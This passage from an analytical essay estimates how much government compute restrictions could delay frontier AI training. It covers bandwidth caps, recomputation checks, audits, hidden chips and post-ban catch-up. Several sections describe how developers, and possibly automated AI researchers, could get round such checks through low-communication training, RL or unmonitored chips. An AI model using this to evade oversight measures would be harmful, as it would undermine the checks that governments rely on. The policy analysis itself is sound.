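Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

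If index scores were rising at twice the old pace, a year-long freeze of training compute would cause a delay of only 3.6 months, compared with 7.1 months at the old pace. This assumes that scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the pace means effective compute grows 15² = 225-fold a year. With training compute still growing fivefold a year before the freeze, efficiency must be improving 45-fold.

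For this to happen, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Compute supplies part of the progress, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Experiments also need compute, so labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the current speed-up at around tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift could mean a gain worth as much to the company as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passes.

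Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in research compute is included. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are a separate use of chips. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would undo much of the acceleration. But he has to infer how much Anthropic's research compute grew in response to faster researchers, and METR saw evidence that was not available to him.

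OpenAI's figures show that the automation is still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex inference code. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

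Inventing methods seems harder for AI than running experiments. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The test covered only one problem, and companies have stronger models now, but the result is a reason not to treat today's AI as a full replacement for researchers.

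That could change soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mostly extrapolate from about a year of data, and they admit they wrote quickly. But several simple extrapolations, including some that ignore further acceleration, put the date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

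### Would automated research escape the restriction?

Clymer estimates a delay of at least a year, roughly the time he thinks developers would need to invent algorithms that work around strict checks. He says "all bets are off" if AI systems are doing rapid research, because those systems might quickly improve the compression and merging methods that already reduce communication.

If research labour increased tenfold while the number of chips stayed the same, a Cobb-Douglas form with equal exponents implies that research would go √10, or about 3.2, times faster. His year would shrink to less than four months, which could be less time than a government needs to install the equipment.

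The opposing view is that automated research would depend on compute even more than human research does, because AI researchers can't think without chips. This is why the guess for the slowdown from a fivefold cut in compute rises from twofold to 3.5-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate bottlenecks, any of which could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research output, and after a fivefold cut in compute it could bring output to at most 40% of the original level.

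Whitfill and Wu similarly conclude that if compute and labour are complements, a software-only explosion is possible only if each improvement in methods makes the next proportional improvement easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. If the two are good substitutes, an explosion looks at least possible. The more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't resolve this, because its model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiment compute.

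Both views can be right about different restrictions. A cap on traffic between racks still lets a company run AI researchers and small experiments inside each rack, so those researchers could search very quickly for a way around the cap. A cap on total research compute limits both the AI researchers and their experiments. Automating research therefore makes limits on communication look weaker and limits on research compute look relatively stronger, provided the limits on research compute count the inference a company uses for its own research.

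Even a successful limit would cause a shorter delay if AI development sped up. A tenfold cut in training compute set developers back about ten months at the old pace, and would set them back about five at twice that pace, if the cut didn't slow research. Those five months might still be valuable if they fell within Calero's "critical window".

### What happens when the restriction ends

Developers could make up some of the lost time after a restriction ends, using chips bought in the meantime and ideas they had not been able to test at full scale. Researchers call the resulting potential for a sudden jump an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can catch up with where it would have been.

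A limit could end suddenly because it expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a rival. It is harder to judge whether progress could then catch up. In one simple model, developers immediately return to the old trend. In the opposite model, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a year's pause delays all later progress by a year. AI Impacts expects the actual result to fall somewhere between the two.

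Suppose a government stops frontier training for a year and then lifts the ban overnight. Companies have kept buying chips to serve customers, so five times as much compute is available for training. Research has continued at half speed, so efficiency has risen by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, instead of threefold. Without the ban, effective compute would have grown 15-fold.

| What happens when the ban ends | Jump in effective compute | Delay that remains |
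|---|---|---|
| Progress resumes from the old level | None | 12 months |
| Only the new ideas are usable, because chip purchases had stopped | 1.7 times | 9.6 months |
| Developers can use part of the new compute well | 3.9 times | 6 months |
| Developers can use all of it | 8.7 times | 2.4 months |
| Full catch-up | 15 times | None |

The middle row assumes that the extra chips would at first be worth only √5 (about 2.2) times the old compute, because developers would have skipped a generation of training runs. Large runs go better when engineers have already found the problems at a smaller scale. Half of the year's delay would disappear. If the first new run took three months, the frontier would make six months of ordinary progress in that time.

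Several feedback loops also make full catch-up less likely. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and help with research, so a company loses some of these benefits while it can't release them. Investors might also buy fewer chips if they expected the ban to last. But a company with highly capable AI researchers could make much better use of the saved chips than this example assumes, and might overtake the old trend.

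Like Davidson, the AI Futures Project sees a "dry tinder" danger in long international agreements, and it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a response. It considers the problem less important for a domestic pause of a year or less.

AI Impacts also suggests the gentler option of raising the ceiling gradually. When the ban ends in the example, developers have five times as much compute as the old ceiling allows, and their stock keeps growing fivefold a year. If the government let the largest permitted run grow tenfold a year, the ceiling would take about 2.3 years to catch up with the available chips. Developers would still recover the lost time, but over years instead of in a single training run.

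## Assessing the question in a week

Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) is the closest thing to a full assessment of fast restrictions. He spent about a week on it, writing it as a private document for people in the field, and then posted it with little polishing.

Clymer assumed that governments had installed each measure correctly, that a developer might hide 5% of its compute, and that developers had today's training methods but no AI systems doing rapid research. One reader suggested inspecting companies' internal documents or banning new releases. Clymer agreed that both were valid, but he had considered only measures that hardware enforces and that don't require trusting existing hardware, which he thought was the right standard for international agreements.

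| Measure | Secure after a year's preparation? | What would make it slow training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables | Yes | Not enough alone |
| Limiting bandwidth | Yes, to about 100 KB per second | Not enough alone |
| Recomputing outputs | Probably | Leakage below 0.01% |
| Wiping memory | Maybe not | A wipe every few minutes |
| Proof of work or memory | Probably | Accounting for over 95% of computation |

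Clymer concluded that existing prototypes would hardly slow training, mostly because developers could turn to RL. Any one of the last three measures would probably give governments at least a year if it met his threshold. He thought that might be enough, because by then governments would have spent two years on verification, including the year of preparation, and might be able to put better security features on chips. Older chips would still lack these features.

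He later added a note saying that the strict measures now looked feasible on short notice, especially proof of memory and recomputation.

### Checking the arithmetic

Clymer writes that Google's traffic comes to 12 billion tokens per second for each rack, but his own inputs give about 6,000. His next figure, 20 KB per second, is about right for 6,000 tokens, so the mistake doesn't affect his bandwidth cap.

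He also writes that a 10 GB gradient would take six months to send at 1 KB per second, but it would take about four. A thousand such steps would still take more than 300 years. He gives the cap as 100 Kb (kilobits) per second in his summary table but as 100 KB (kilobytes) per second, eight times as much, in his text.

Clymer writes in his main text that training is already near the point where bigger batches stop helping. But in his appendix, the AI model Claude estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches only 1% to 40% of that point, depending on the model's design. If so, bigger batches could cut communication by far more than the tenfold reduction he allows for. Even then, ordinary training wouldn't be feasible under his cap, because the appendix's figures still imply about 250,000 steps for a run on 15 trillion tokens.

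None of these slips changes his verdict. His claim that developers could keep only one rollout in a hundred matters much more, and published tests don't support it. Someone checking an assessment like this should probably spend an hour on the arithmetic and the rest of the day on the papers behind it.

### A seven-day plan

| Day | Deciding quantity | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scenario and target | Who must obey, and what the rule limits | The text of the order or treaty |
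| 2. Date each measure | Months until it binds at every site | Engineers who have built one, and lawyers |
| 3. Estimate the slowdown | Slowdown of the best training method still available | Training runs under a real cap |
| 4. Estimate unmonitored compute | Share of a developer's chips that escape | Two counts made by different methods |
| 5. Convert to delay | How much progress comes from methods, and how far research slows | Models fitted to companies' records |
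| 6. Vary the assumptions | The input that moves the answer most | The ranges from days 2 to 5 |
| 7. Invite attacks | The cheapest way to keep training | People who train large models |

On the first day, a reader can easily mistake answers to different questions for a disagreement. The AI Futures Project also spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals, and concluded that the United States could start slowing its companies almost at once. It was considering a domestic order with auditors inside the companies, while Clymer was considering rivals who take nothing on trust.

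Some people disagree about the international case. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to work logs, code and messages. This would need no new technology. It would expose trade secrets, but the article argues that states can steal those anyway. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), the blogger David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, because the technical tools aren't ready. Both could be right, since the choice depends on how much exposure the two governments would accept.

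The choice of what to restrict also needs care. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying mostly on checks that allow only inference. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue.

People dating a measure often mistake an announcement or a first demonstration for a working system. The White House says that leading American AI companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). That could shorten the wait for a domestic order, but auditors hired to monitor safety won't necessarily count chips. For international rules, Harack thinks verification in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, while Clymer's estimate is one year. Cankaya lists manufacturing secure network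 taps in large numbers among the unresolved questions. A range of one to three years reflects this uncertainty better than either estimate alone.

The usual mistake on the third day is to measure how much a restriction slows the old way of training. *FCDP* (2026), a paper on training over slow networks, reports that ordinary training of a model with 10 billion weights on 16 chips became 5.9 times slower when 10-gigabit Ethernet replaced a 100-gigabit connection. *SPICE* (2026) tests a method that sends only about 3% of a model's numbers in each message, and reports that cutting the connection from 10 gigabits to 1 made little difference to speed. An assessor who had only the first result would badly overestimate the effect of slower connections on training.

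The common error in estimating unmonitored compute is to mistake a share of the world's chips for a share of one country's. Counting again by another method helps catch this. ChinaTalk estimated China's compute once by adding up the chips it could have obtained and once from what its companies would need to train and serve their models. Even a careful single count can leave a wide range. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom.

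A long-run rule for converting compute into delay can overstate the effect of a short restriction. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon, but only after research has adjusted to the slower growth. Applying this rule to a one-year freeze gives no progress and a delay of 12 months. Following the adjustment through the year, as the earlier illustration did, gives a delay of about eight months.

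On day six, assessors often vary inputs as if they were independent. But faster AI research would both speed up ordinary progress and help developers find ways round a restriction, so at least one test should vary those two inputs together.

On the last day, engineers should say both whether the equipment works and how they would train a model if it did. Dean and Larsen (2026) did something similar on paper in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They listed attacks on their own method of auditing compute, judged the basic version too weak for a slowdown, and proposed additions that they think could limit the error to about 6%.

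### A combined estimate for three cases

The following is an illustrative estimate of how far a restriction would have set back the frontier 24 months after the decision to impose it. Several of the inputs are guesses. Without a restriction, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, including a factor of three from better methods.

delay in months = 12 × ln S ÷ ln 15 + 0.41 × T × (1 − r)

Here S is how many times longer the largest runs take once developers have adapted, T is the number of months the restriction has been in force, and r is the pace of research on methods compared with normal. The 0.41 is ln 3 ÷ ln 15, the share of ordinary progress that comes from methods. The delay can't exceed T, because developers keep the models they already have.

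The values in each cell run from the strongest restriction to the weakest.

| Input | Domestic order with auditors | International cap of 10 MB per second | Same cap, then recomputation and wipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until it starts | 1, 3, 6 | 6, 9, 12 | Cap as before; checks after 12, 15, 18 |
| Cut or slowdown | Research compute cut 5, 3.3, 2.5 times | Largest runs 10, 3, 1 times slower | As before, then only hidden chips can train |
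| Pace of research (r) | 0.33, 0.47, 0.57 | 0.7, 0.9, 1 | As before, then zero |
| Hidden share of chips | Counted in the cut | Left out | 1%, 3%, 5% |
| **Delay after 24 months** | **6, 4, 3 months** | **12, 5, 0 months** | **18, 12, 6 months** |

Restricting compute domestically requires a valid order and reliable records of how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction short of switching chips off needs such records, because a company could do forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

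In an example by Dean and Larsen, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, a 3.3-fold cut. If another 6% escaped the audit, the cut would be only 2.5-fold. The fivefold cut is the effective cut under the AI Futures Project's compute floors. The company is assumed to protect its final runs, which use a tenth of its research compute, so S is 1 and the whole cut falls on its experiments. The speed of research then varies with the square root of the compute left for experiments.

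The cap's value of ten is the earlier estimate for pretraining with compressed updates. The weakest value allows for better methods and for a shift to RL, which such a cap barely slows. The middle value, three, is a guess. The table leaves out hidden chips because they would change the middle result by less than half a month.

In the third case, the checks stop all research on monitored chips. Final runs take about 5% of a company's compute, so a developer that had hidden 3% of its compute could still do one run at 60% of the size that was normal when the checks began. In the middle case, this would give it about 17 times the effective compute it had at the time of the decision. That is 12.5 months of ordinary progress in 24 months, or a delay of nearly 12 months.

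### Which input moves the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| What changes | Domestic order | Cap | Cap, then checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 months | 5 | 12 |
| Starting date (of the checks, in the third case) | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 9 to 14 |
| Size of the cut or slowdown | 4 to 6 | 1 to 11 | 9 to 12 |
| Hidden share, from 1% to 5% | Not applied | Hardly any change | 9 to 14 |
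| Progress was already twice as fast | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Developers get round the newest measure after four months | Not applied | 1 | 7 |

The cap's effect depends almost entirely on how well developers can train under it. The starting date hardly matters over this period, because slower training sets developers back by a fixed amount. An assessor with a spare day should therefore use it to study low-communication training, even if the installation schedule is very uncertain.

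In the third case, a workaround would matter most, because developers could use their whole fleet again and most of the time gained would disappear. The date of the checks and the hidden share are the next most important factors, and each could change the result by about five months.

Faster AI progress lengthens the delay from the domestic order, because the order slows research and research would then account for more of the progress. It shortens the delay from the cap, because faster progress makes up the setback sooner. If AI systems were also doing the research, the delay from the domestic order would rise to about ten months.

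The domestic order looks weak because it allows research to continue. A rule requiring all compute to serve outside customers would stop frontier training, so each month in force would add about a month of delay. The AI Futures Project expects China to catch up after about a year, which limits how long the United States would be likely to keep such a rule.

Under the model, extreme slowdowns also appear to add little to a short restriction. If a measure makes the largest training runs 15 times slower, a developer needs a year of ordinary growth in chips and methods to match its current AI model, so a thousandfold slowdown couldn't delay it any further during that year. The larger factor matters for agreements that last several years.

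These results leave out any catch-up after the restriction ends. They also depend on the assumption that research compute contributes to progress smoothly and predictably. That assumption may be badly wrong if a few large experiments drive most progress.

### What a week can't settle

Nobody can find out in a week how well low-communication training works across thousands of racks, because testing it would take a frontier company's cluster and probably months of tuning. Estimating how many chips a rival has hidden is a job for intelligence agencies. An assessor also can't know how quickly AI researchers would find a workaround, or how long companies could keep improving models with RL without a new pretrained base.

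Small experiments could still narrow some of the ranges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the code for their four-chip test, and their suggested next steps include better hardware, RL and updating only a small fraction of the weights. A team could repeat the test with those additions in a few days. The original monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and raised an alarm when traffic was too high, instead of limiting it. By imposing a real cap, the team could directly measure how much training slows.

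A test on a smaller model needs a proportionally lower cap, or it will make the restriction look weaker than it is. If a training step takes equally long, a limit of 10 MB per second on a model with a trillion weights is comparable to 10 KB per second on one with a billion. The lowest speed in *SPICE* is 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second, more than twelve times even the full-size cap, but the paper's set-up would be a good template for tests at much lower speeds. The team should compare how good the models are after the same number of hours, since a method can process text quickly while the model learns less from it.

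A second group could train a small model by RL with old weights, heavy selection of rollouts and few chips for updates, all at once. Researchers have mostly tested these handicaps separately, and the combination might be much worse than any one alone. A collapse in training would be a reason to raise the estimated slowdown, though a good result on a small model wouldn't prove that the strategy works at the frontier.

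The most useful measurements may not require any training. A company could record the traffic of one busy customer-serving rack for a week, including images and the work of AI agents, to learn how low a cap on traffic could go without hurting customers. It could also rerun a few thousand of the rack's requests and count how many honest answers fail to match, to learn how often recomputation would wrongly flag an honest company.
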